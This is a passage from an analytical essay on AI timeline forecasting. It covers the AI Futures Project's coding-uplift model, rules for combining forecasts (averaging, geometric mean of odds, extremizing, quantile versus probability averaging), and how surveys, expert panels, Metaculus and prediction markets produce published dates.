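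Doubling the speed of coding would have a smaller effect, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run. The model therefore separates coding from "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments. Research taste matters most after the Automated Coder arrives, in the part of the model that simulates how quickly AI takes over the rest of AI research.

In its August 2026 update, AI Futures Project acknowledged two problems with using time horizons to set the requirement: nobody knew what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and disagreement over superexponential growth could produce vastly different predictions. The second had been titotal's main point. The group added two other ways to set the requirement, and each author now decides how to weight the three.

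The authors favour *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI provides no help, so the authors extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that takes 21 months from August 2026, until about May 2028. The full model adds changes in the growth of computing power and research labour, but this simpler calculation shows which inputs matter.

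| Kokotajlo's inputs, with one change | Months to an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| No change | 21 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | 25 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 |
| Present uplift is 4 | 13 |
| Present uplift is 1.04 | 44 |

The end point matters much less than it did with time horizons, as the authors intended. Most of the uncertainty is now about the present uplift. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026, but people who build AI may well overestimate how much it helps them. The lowest and highest of these figures lead to dates about two and a half years apart.

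Employee surveys also provide the best evidence on how fast uplift is growing. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean that the amount above 1 doubled every two months. The authors lengthened the doubling time to three and a half months because the latest model was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. A steady bias in employees' answers would not affect the estimated growth rate much, but the estimate would be too high if employees had become more prone to exaggerate.

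The remaining method uses the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many tests, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The authors expect revenue growth to slow to between five and seven times a year. They guess how much revenue a company would have when it first achieved an Automated Coder. At those growth rates, a tenfold error in that guess moves the forecast date by only 14 to 17 months. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers rather than to train models.

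### Why the medians moved

The group moved its forecasts to later dates during 2025 and to earlier dates in 2026. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), relaying a report in *The Guardian*, says that the December revision put the group's forecast for autonomous coding in the early 2030s and for superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo's own median for the Automated Coder was earlier, in late 2029. The group attributed most of the delay to its new model, in which partly automated research speeds up progress less than it had assumed.

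Kokotajlo moved his forecast to mid-2028 in April 2026, and Lifland made a similar change, from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The forecasts moved partly because AI Futures Project switched to Time Horizon 1.1, METR's revised set of measurements, and estimated that horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. But Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. He could not have derived this change from measurements, because no such system exists.

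By a rough calculation, that judgement could account for more than a third of the shift of about eighteen months in his median. Cutting the requirement from three years to one removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings, which take about seven months at 4.5 months each. That share would be smaller if the last doublings before the milestone are faster than today's, as he expects. Someone who shares his reading of the data but still thinks the requirement is three years should therefore have moved their median by less than he did.

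The August update moved the dates slightly earlier again. Kokotajlo set his date a month before the model's because events had followed the *AI 2027* scenario fairly closely. Brendan Halstead, another author, thought the model was too confident, so he lowered its probabilities from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. Lifland again allowed extra time for undiscovered mistakes, though less than before because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. He also worried that a shortage of training data might slow progress more than the model assumes.

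Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him almost the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent studies would provide, because he chose the inputs for all three methods and all three rely on the same projections of computing power and algorithmic progress. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had already seen the output of the simple uplift model when he chose his inputs.

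The August update also based all the forecasts on the assumption that progress will be as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, the authors had not agreed whether their dates allowed for government intervention and other deliberate slowdowns, and some had assumed the dates did not. The earlier medians are therefore not strictly comparable with the new ones.

### Using a model without trusting its date

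Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard of Cotra's model. His summary in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* lists its complexity and its many uncertain estimates as weaknesses. He still found it useful for setting limits on plausible dates, as he explains in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Someone who expects transformative AI much later than the model's estimates can identify which of its inputs they reject.

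The invented team can do this with its own model. The milestone is 5.4 doublings away and the deadline is 48 months away, so AI systems will reach it in time unless each doubling takes longer than about nine months. The member who gives only a 10% chance has to believe that doublings will probably take that long, that something will interrupt progress, or that nobody will publish a qualifying result. Other members can ask her which of these she believes and on what evidence, which they could not have done with the 10% alone.

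A model also shows which measurements would be most useful. A careful study of coding uplift would narrow the AI Futures Project's range more than another argument about whether an Automated Coder requires an uplift of 20 or 32. For Cotra's model, the most valuable research would have been on algorithmic progress, the input she had spent the least time on. She had let readers change the inputs, and the blogger Nostalgebraist noticed early on that the result depended heavily on a few rough guesses. To find the inputs that matter most, a modeller has to vary each one over the whole range she considers possible. If Cotra had tried only values close to 30% a year, she would have concluded that algorithmic progress hardly mattered.

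Finally, a model can estimate the effect of a decision even if its dates are wrong. The AI Futures Project now simulates the leading company's training runs, partly to predict what would happen if governments limited the computing power available for AI development. An error in the estimate of today's coding uplift would shift the predicted dates both with and without a limit, so the difference between them may be more reliable than either date. An error in the estimate of how much research depends on computing power would not cancel out, because it would directly change the predicted effect of the limit.

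## Rules for combining forecasts

The five members of the invented team disagree about whether a system will master month-long tasks by the end of 2030, but a planner using their work needs one figure. The usual advice is to combine the forecasts instead of picking the best one. *Combining Probability Predictions* (Satopää, 2024) reports considerable evidence that a combined single-number forecast is typically more accurate than any of the forecasts in it.

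### Why averages help, and where the gain stops

Averaging helps because people's errors partly cancel. If the forecasts are *x*ᵢ, their average is *m* and the true value is *t*, then

(*m* − *t*)² = average of (*x*ᵢ − *t*)² − average of (*x*ᵢ − *m*)².

The squared error of the average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Variance cannot be negative, so the average forecast never does worse than the members do on average. For example, if the team's milestone arrives in time, the members' Brier scores average 0.30, while their mean forecast of 55% scores 0.20. The difference is the variance of the five forecasts.

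The average may still be less accurate than most of the individual forecasts on a single question. If the milestone is reached in time, the forecasts of 95%, 80% and 60% will all have been more accurate than the 55% average. Over many questions, the average is usually more accurate than the people who made those forecasts, because different people come closest each time and the average is seldom as far off as the worst forecast.

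This advantage is smaller when people make the same mistakes, just as correlated questions reveal less about a forecaster's skill. If *n* forecasters have equal error variance and each pair of errors has correlation *r*, their average keeps this fraction of one person's error variance:

(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

| Forecasters | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 44% | 68% |
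| 20 | 5% | 34% | 62% |
| 100 | 1% | 31% | 60% |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging a hundred forecasts leaves 31% of the error variance of a single forecast, compared with 1% if the errors were independent. That average is only slightly more accurate than the average of three independent forecasts, and adding more people cannot reduce the variance below 30%. The team would gain more from one outsider with different evidence than from dozens of colleagues who have studied the same METR charts.

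Averaging does not reduce an error that everyone makes in the same direction. If nearly every group underestimates AI progress, as Todd found, the average of the groups will be an underestimate too. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, used forecasts from geopolitical tournaments to separate the ways combining helps. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing random noise. Prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and drew more information from the forecasters.

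### One figure from five probabilities

The team's probabilities are 95%, 80%, 60%, 30% and 10%. Four common rules give these results.

| Rule | Combined probability (invented team) |
|---|---|
| Mean | 55% |
| Median | 60% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 58% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 1.5 | 62% |

To use the third rule, the team converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives 19, 4, 1.5, 0.43 and 0.11. The fifth root of their product is 1.40, which corresponds to a probability of 58%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer. *Extremizing* then multiplies the average logarithm by a factor, here 1.5, which moves the probability further from 50%.

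The mean is appropriate if the planner thinks one of the five has the right view but has no idea which. The median limits the effect of a single extreme answer, but it also discards whatever that forecaster knows. The geometric mean of odds gives more influence to people who are very confident. If the member at 10% changed her forecast to 0.1%, the median would stay at 60% and the mean would drop only to 53%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to 35%. If she said 0%, the geometric mean of odds would be 0% whatever the others thought. That much influence is useful if she knows of a decisive obstacle and harmful if she is overconfident.

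The odds rule also gives the same forecast whether the team updates on new evidence before or after combining. Suppose the team sees evidence that is three times as probable if the milestone will arrive in time as if it won't. Each member should triple her odds, which also triples the geometric mean of the odds, so the combined forecast rises to 81% in either order. With the mean, however, the team gets 71% if the members update first and 79% if it updates the combined 55%.

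Some evidence supports working with odds. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) proposes a rule based on log odds with only one adjustable number, which leaves little room to fit noise. The rule beat several widely used ones on a dataset in which more than 1,300 experts forecast 69 geopolitical events. But the choice hardly matters for the invented team, because all four results are within seven points of one another.

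### When to extremize

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) first argues that averaging is biased near the ends of the probability scale. If the best possible estimate is 99%, an upward error can add at most one point, while a downward error can subtract dozens, so the mean of many noisy estimates will be too low. The median largely avoids this problem.

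The other reason applies to the median as well. A forecaster who knows she has seen only part of the evidence sensibly stays closer to 50% than she would if that were all the evidence. If other people have seen the rest, the group knows more than any member's forecast reflects. For example, if five people start from even odds and each reaches 60% on separate evidence, their combined evidence justifies odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%, but any average of their forecasts is still 60%.

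Baron and colleagues apply the correction

*p*^*a*/(*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*),

which multiplies the log odds by *a*. They looked for the best value of *a* on 80 yes-or-no questions from the Good Judgment Project's first year, dividing forecasters by how expert they considered themselves on each question.

| Forecasters | Combined by | Best factor | Reduction in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 21% |
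| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 9% |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 29% |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 17% |

The experts' forecasts needed less correction, presumably because the experts thought they were missing less information. After correction, the less expert group's mean was the most accurate of the four. These gains are somewhat overstated, because Baron and colleagues chose the correction factors using the same questions on which they measured the gains. Baron and colleagues have also found cases where the best factor was below 1, presumably because people's judgements were already much too extreme.

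Extremizing is unjustified when the forecasters share their evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate this with a basket that contains a fair coin and a two-headed one. Someone draws a coin, and two forecasters who each see it land heads once put the chance that it is two-headed at 2/3. The right combined forecast is still 2/3 if they watched the same flip, but 4/5 if they watched different flips. The two forecasts are identical in both cases, so whoever combines them has to know whether the evidence was shared. Satopää and colleagues recommend averaging the forecasts of people who work closely together and using stronger methods for people with separate sources. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that the average forecast of superforecasters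 who work in a team often needs little or no extremizing, because their forecasts have already converged.

Extremizing can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, argue that the starting point should be the base rate known to everyone, not 50%. Their example is rain in Phoenix, which falls on about 10% of days, so a forecast of 40% is more extreme than one of 30%. If two forecasters each move from 10% to 30% on separate evidence, Bayes' theorem gives a combined forecast of 62%. Extremizing away from 50% by a factor of 2 would instead lower the forecast from 30% to 16%. They also show that when forecasters share enough information, the best combined forecast can be less extreme than the average.

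There is no agreed base rate for AI milestones. If the invented team uses a base rate of 50%, a factor of 1.5 turns its 58% into 62%. With a base rate of 30% the result is 72%, and with 70% it is 52%. The factor is also a free choice, an objection raised in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, and the team has no large set of similar, resolved questions to estimate it from. The members work together and rely on much the same measurements, so they should leave the combined figure as it is.

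### Combining whole distributions

A planner usually needs probabilities for more than one year. Suppose two forecasters give bell-shaped distributions, each with a standard deviation of 3 years, but one has a median of 2030 and the other a median of 2040. The planner can average their probabilities, taking the mean of the two chances of arrival by each date. Or she can average their quantiles, taking the mean of the two 10th percentiles, then of the two medians, and so on.

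| | Averaging probabilities | Averaging quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2035 | 2035 |
| Standard deviation | 5.8 years | 3 years |
| Chance of arrival before 2030 | 25% | 5% |
| Chance of arrival within two years of 2035 | 15% | 50% |

Two forecasters have medians of 2030 and 2040, each with a standard deviation of 3 years. Averaging their probabilities gives a variance of 3² + 5² = 34, which is each forecaster's own variance plus the variance between their medians. The standard deviation is then about 5.8 years. Averaging their quantiles gives a standard deviation of 3 years, so the result looks as certain as either forecast, although the medians are ten years apart and nobody has added any evidence. It also gives a 50% chance to a period around 2035 that each forecaster considered only 15% likely.

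*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, an earlier paper led by Lichtendahl, nevertheless makes a good case for averaging quantiles. The two averages always have the same mean, and the quantile average always has the lower variance. The quantile average did better on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, whether the probability average was overconfident or underconfident.

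Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, found the opposite in 49 studies of expert judgement. He tested whether the true values fell within the combined distributions about as often as they should. Quantile averages failed this test at the 5% level in 28 studies, while equally weighted averages of probabilities failed it in 2. Chance alone would produce about two or three failures even if every distribution were accurate.

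The two results are compatible if the best method depends on why forecasters disagree. Economists who forecast next year's inflation mostly share a picture of how the economy works, and their estimates differ only a little. Averaging quantiles removes some of that noise without widening the distribution. Forecasters of AI often disagree about the process itself. One may expect more computing power to be enough to reach a milestone around 2030, while another thinks researchers still need several new ideas and expects it around 2040. Averaging their quantiles would centre the forecast on 2035, which neither expects, so averaging probabilities is the defensible choice. When several forecasters share each theory, an aggregator could average quantiles within each group and then average probabilities across the groups.

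*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes taking, for each date, the median of the forecasters' probabilities of arrival by that date. The median is better calibrated than the mean when the forecasters are independent and well calibrated, but forecasters of AI may be neither. With only two forecasters, the median equals the mean.

### Good Judgment's results and weighting by past performance

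The Good Judgment Project provides the best-known evidence for combining forecasts. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes the project's most successful rule. It took a weighted average of forecasters' log odds, with more weight on recent forecasts and on people who had been accurate or put in more effort, then multiplied the result by a factor estimated from earlier data. This rule outperformed the project's other methods in each of four years. It beat the simple mean of a control group by as much as 60%, and its combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 86% of cases.

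The 60% is a maximum, and because it comes from a comparison with a control group, it may include gains from training and teamwork as well as from the rule. Baron and colleagues found improvements of 9 to 29%, which are a cleaner measure of what extremizing alone can add. The 86% is hard to interpret without knowing how often someone would have been right by always predicting no change. For AI timelines, the few forecasts scored after 25 years are a better guide.

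The project's teams were more accurate than people working alone in all four years, although discussion could have made the forecasters' errors more alike. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues describe groups of about ten people that they ran in the same tournament. Participants answered alone, saw one another's answers, discussed them and then anonymously gave second estimates, which the researchers combined. Correlations between participants' answers were effectively the same before and after discussion, which suggests that the invented team could safely use this procedure.

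Weighting people by past performance is more controversial. Its supporters can point to Good Judgment's superforecasters, whose accuracy persisted year after year and so cannot have been only luck. Opponents argue that lasting differences between experts are too hard to measure. Hanea and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights often do about as well as more sophisticated schemes. In Cooke's 49 studies, performance weighting had no advantage on the accuracy test, which it failed 3 times, compared with 2 for equal weights.

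Organisers usually set performance weights by asking experts extra questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For AI timelines, it is hard to find questions that test the right skill. Accuracy in forecasting next year's benchmark results may not show who has that skill, and no expert has a record of predicting when machines would master month-long tasks, because machines have never done so.

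Weights based on noise make a forecast worse. If the forecasters are in fact equally good, a weighted average keeps

*r* + (1 − *r*) × (sum of the squared weights)

of one person's error variance. With five people and a correlation of 0.3, equal weights keep 44%. Weights of 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10% keep 52%. They can also change the answer a great deal. Giving half the weight to the member at 95% and dividing the rest equally raises the team's mean from 55% to 70%, while favouring the member at 10% in the same way lowers it to 38%. The choice of whom to trust moves the forecast much more than the choice between mean, median and odds.

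When forecasters have no track record, their forecasts can be weighted by self-rated expertise. Hanea and colleagues think organisers should avoid weights based on anything except performance, but Baron and colleagues got better scores by using forecasters' ratings of their own expertise on each question. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) also used self-ratings, and its model produced well-calibrated probabilities from the forecasts of more than 2,300 experts on 166 political events. People who rate themselves experts on an election probably know more about it than others do, but it is less clear that this holds for AI researchers who rate themselves experts on the 2040s. Equal weights are therefore a sensible default for the team.

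### Epoch AI's weighting of published timelines

Forecasters can assign weights to models as well as to people. In a review of forecasts available in 2022, Epoch AI asked eight of its staff how much they trusted each of five timeline models.

| Model | Average weight | Range of weights | Probability by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 50% | 14–83% | 47% | 2052 |
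| Semi-informative priors | 28% | 8–50% | 11% | after 2100 |
| Phase transitions | 16% | 4–29% | 8% | after 2100 |
| Insights-based model | 3% | 0–15% | 8% | after 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation | 3% | 0–7% | 25% | 2064 |

The second model, by Tom Davidson, estimates the chance of success mainly from how much research has been done without producing transformative AI. The third is based on how often the world economy has shifted to a faster mode of growth. The fourth extrapolates the rate of past discoveries, and the last estimates when people could simulate a human brain.

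Epoch AI combined the models by averaging their probabilities. It reasoned that each model gives the probability of transformative AI if its assumptions are true, so

P(AI) = P(assumptions 1) × P(AI | assumptions 1) + P(assumptions 2) × P(AI | assumptions 2) + …

The formula works if exactly one set of assumptions is true. It assigns no probability to all five being wrong, so someone who distrusts the whole list would have to add that possibility. The combined median was 2089.

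Epoch AI also weighted five judgement-based forecasts, which came from a survey of AI researchers, Metaculus, Cotra, Karnofsky and Samotsvety. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records, received the most weight, at 40%. Because each forecast was meant to reflect everything its makers knew, Epoch AI combined them with the geometric mean of odds. The combined forecast had a median of 2045, which was 44 years earlier than the models' median.

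The choice of rule explains little of the gap between the judgement-based and model-based forecasts. Applied directly to the published probabilities for 2050, the mean and the odds rule both give 57% for the judgements. For the models, the mean gives 29% and the odds rule gives 24%. Epoch AI's own figure for the models is 27%, because it first fitted smooth curves to the forecasts. A larger cause of the gap is that three of the models put most of their probability after 2100.

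Epoch AI warned that its combined timelines were sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the rule for combining forecasts. For the 2050 probability, the weights seem to matter more. The models' average ranges from 16% to 41% depending on which staff member's weights are used. The effect of the rule is clearer in the median date. If Epoch AI had averaged quantiles, the insights-based model's median would have counted as at least the year 3000. Even with a weight of 3%, that model would have delayed the combined median by at least 28 years compared with giving the 3% to Cotra's model.

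The ten forecasts are also not independent. Cotra derived her personal forecast from her own model with revised inputs, and Karnofsky drew on several of the models, including hers. Metaculus users and the Samotsvety forecasters could have read them all. An average that weighted the two lists equally would give 25% to Cotra's model and 8.5% to her personal forecast, so about a third of the total would depend directly on one framework. Her underestimate of algorithmic progress would affect more of the result than the weights suggest.

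A combined forecast should weight lines of evidence instead of publications. Suppose three forecasts are equally accurate, two have errors with a correlation of 0.8, and the third has errors independent of both. The weights that minimise the error variance are about 26% for each of the related forecasts and 47% for the independent one. Nobody can measure such correlations for AI timelines, but a forecaster can identify which sources would have to change if a particular input were wrong, and make those sources share a single weight.

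## Surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms

Most published AI timelines already combine many people's forecasts. Each date depends on who answered, what they stood to gain, and the method used to turn their answers into a single figure.

| Source | Who answers | Reward | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys | Authors of recent papers at leading AI venues | About $50, whatever they answer | Mean of the curves fitted to each person's answers |
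| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Invited experts, superforecasters and members of the public | Incentives on questions that can be scored | Usually each group's median answer |
| Metaculus | Anyone who registers | Points, and prizes in some tournaments | A combination that favours recent forecasts |
| Prediction markets | Anyone willing to stake money | Profit or loss | The current price |
| AI forecasters | Language models, often with a search tool | None | One answer, or an average of several |

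### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

In October 2023 AI Impacts surveyed about 20,000 researchers who had recently published at one of five AI conferences or in a leading journal, and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For machines that could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, the dates were 2037 and 2116 respectively. Both questions concerned what would be feasible, whether or not employers adopted it.

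To calculate these dates, Grace and colleagues took three points from each respondent, such as the years by which a milestone was 10%, 50% and 90% likely. They fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's points, then averaged the curves at each date. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, which the fitted curve turned into 99.98%. But when Adamczewski used flexible curves that matched every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

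The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks (2047) and occupations (2116) is a bigger problem. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the gap. However, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had thought of a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about that job may have led them to give later dates. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap.

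The answer format also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance of machines doing every task after 17 years. The combined forecast of the other half, who gave probabilities for fixed years, reached 50% after 34 years. Adamczewski's tables of the unprocessed answers show the same effect and the range of opinion.

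| Question | 15th percentile of answers | Median answer | 85th percentile of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance for all tasks | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Chance of all tasks within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Years until a 50% chance for all occupations | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Chance of all occupations within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |

The median respondent to AI Impacts gave a date 20 years away when asked for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks, but gave only a 30% chance when asked how likely this was within 20 years.

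The shaded band around AI Impacts' published curve is a confidence interval for the average, so readers can easily miss how much the respondents disagreed. The band narrowed between 2022 and 2023, even though opinions had not converged, because nearly four times as many people answered.

Adamczewski also tried other ways of combining the answers. Averaging the years themselves doesn't work because a few people gave enormous numbers, which pushed the mean answer for a 50% chance of automating every occupation to about 784,000 years. The more reasonable methods still produce very different dates.

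| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's figure of 2110 for occupations differs slightly from the published 2116. He prefers the last row, though he has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean here. He merged the questions because the tasks date has received far more publicity than the occupations date, and a single figure would stop people from choosing the one they like. That is a fair complaint, but 2073 is a compromise between two contradictory answers, and nobody knows which is closer to what researchers believe. Quoting both dates is more informative, as is quoting the spread. By his calculation, a quarter of respondents gave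 less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%.

### Who replies, and what has changed since 2016

The response rate was 15%, so respondents could differ from non-respondents. Critics often suspect that researchers who worry about AI are more willing to take part. AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that about 10% of respondents said the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them.

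Some of the biases AI Impacts could measure would make its published date too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and they gave earlier dates than other respondents for when machines would do every task. Portfolio reports that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of the opposite error, that expert surveys may over-represent people optimistic about their field's potential. Comparing researchers who responded with those who didn't cannot rule this out, because both groups chose to work on AI.

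Grace and colleagues also caution that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical forces that affect progress. The large sample of 2,778 gives a more precise estimate of the respondents' average opinion, but it does not make that opinion better informed.

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers four times using almost the same questions. In 2016 it received 352 replies, 21% of the authors it contacted, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the combined forecast put a 50% chance on machines doing every task within 45 years, or by about 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. In December 2024, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the latest survey and received 2,052 replies (10%), of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The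 50% date was 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, so the gap between the two had narrowed to 56 years. AI Impacts published these results in September 2026, but they reflect what researchers thought at the end of 2024.

The 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023 may overstate how much opinion changed. Over the same period, the dates for 32 specific tasks moved earlier by only one year on average. A small change in opinion can move a distant median a long way. Where a combined curve climbs by one percentage point a year, for example, adding ten points to everyone's probability brings the 50% date forward by about ten years.

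The series also can't show who changed their minds, because each round mostly reaches different people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that contacted both new respondents and some from 2016. The returning respondents had moved their 50% date from 2062 to 2076, while the newcomers gave 2060, which on its own would have suggested that opinion had not changed.

### A panel that keeps the same members

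The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, so it can track changes in individuals' views. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public, and the panel also includes superforecasters. In the first wave, in summer 2025, and again in the eighth, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Although the averages changed only modestly, the institute reports that 15% of participants moved up by more than a whole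 level and 11% moved down by more than a whole level.

In the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts gave an 80% chance that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100, with a median of 2050 if it does. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median of 2047. The experts' 25% and 75% points, 2039 and 2065, describe how uncertain a typical expert is, not how much experts disagree with one another, which could be much more or less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that when the panel was asked whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter only 30%. The three-year difference between the two groups' AGI medians is very small by comparison.

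The same survey wave included questions about METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate, the measure the invented team uses. The longest such horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| First horizon of at least 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

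The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months takes about 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes about 1.2 more, and if that doesn't happen until 2030, each doubling takes at least 29 months. An expert could expect such an abrupt slowdown, or doubt that METR will still be measuring. The two medians may also come from different people. But many panelists probably answered the two questions without comparing their answers, much as the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did with growth and AGI.

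### The dispute over three scenarios

In the panel's first wave, the institute described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what share of panelists would eventually choose each as the best match. Even in the "slow" scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, make songs as good as a major record label's, and control household robots that load dishwashers in some homes. Critics objected that people who expected less progress had no scenario to choose, and that calling this much progress "slow" might influence answers.

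One of the report's authors replied that panelists were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened, and that more options would have made the survey more tiring. The three options therefore cover every possible outcome, but the answers still aren't much use for timelines, because a vote for "slow" could come from someone who expects almost no progress or someone who expects an assistant that can do a day's programming.

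The institute has corrected the separate error that titotal analysed. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, its report now presents the 23% for "rapid" progress as an expected share of the vote. The 80% for the AGI question, by contrast, is a probability, because the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. Panelists might still take years to recognise AGI, or might recognise it too early.

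### Metaculus and the weight of recent forecasts

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and people choose which questions to answer. The site keeps each person's latest forecast and numbers the forecasts from the oldest, 1, to the newest. Forecast number *n* then gets a weight proportional to

*e*^√*n*.

For a yes-or-no question, the community forecast is the weighted median of forecasters' probabilities. For a date, it is the weighted average of their distributions, so it preserves disagreement between those who expect an early arrival and those who expect a late one.

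On a question with 1,600 forecasters, the newest 55 or so forecasts carry half the total weight, and the newest 175 carry about 90%. A forecast halfway down the list has roughly a hundred-thousandth of the newest one's weight. This weighting lets the community forecast respond to news without waiting for updates from people who have lost interest. It also means that far fewer people's opinions determine the date than the number of forecasters shown beside the question suggests.

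The people who keep updating their forecasts are probably those who follow AI news most closely, and they may be the most excited by it. When a new model comes out, the published date can move because these enthusiasts log in and update, even if nobody else has changed their mind. Users can also see the community forecast on most questions, which tempts them to stay near it. Points for accuracy do little to discourage copying when a question may stay open for decades.

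### Prediction markets

In a typical prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 60 cents, traders commonly read this as a 60% chance. Someone who thinks the true chance is 80% expects to profit by buying, and her purchases push the price up. People who risk more money therefore have more influence on the price, and they may be better informed or just richer.

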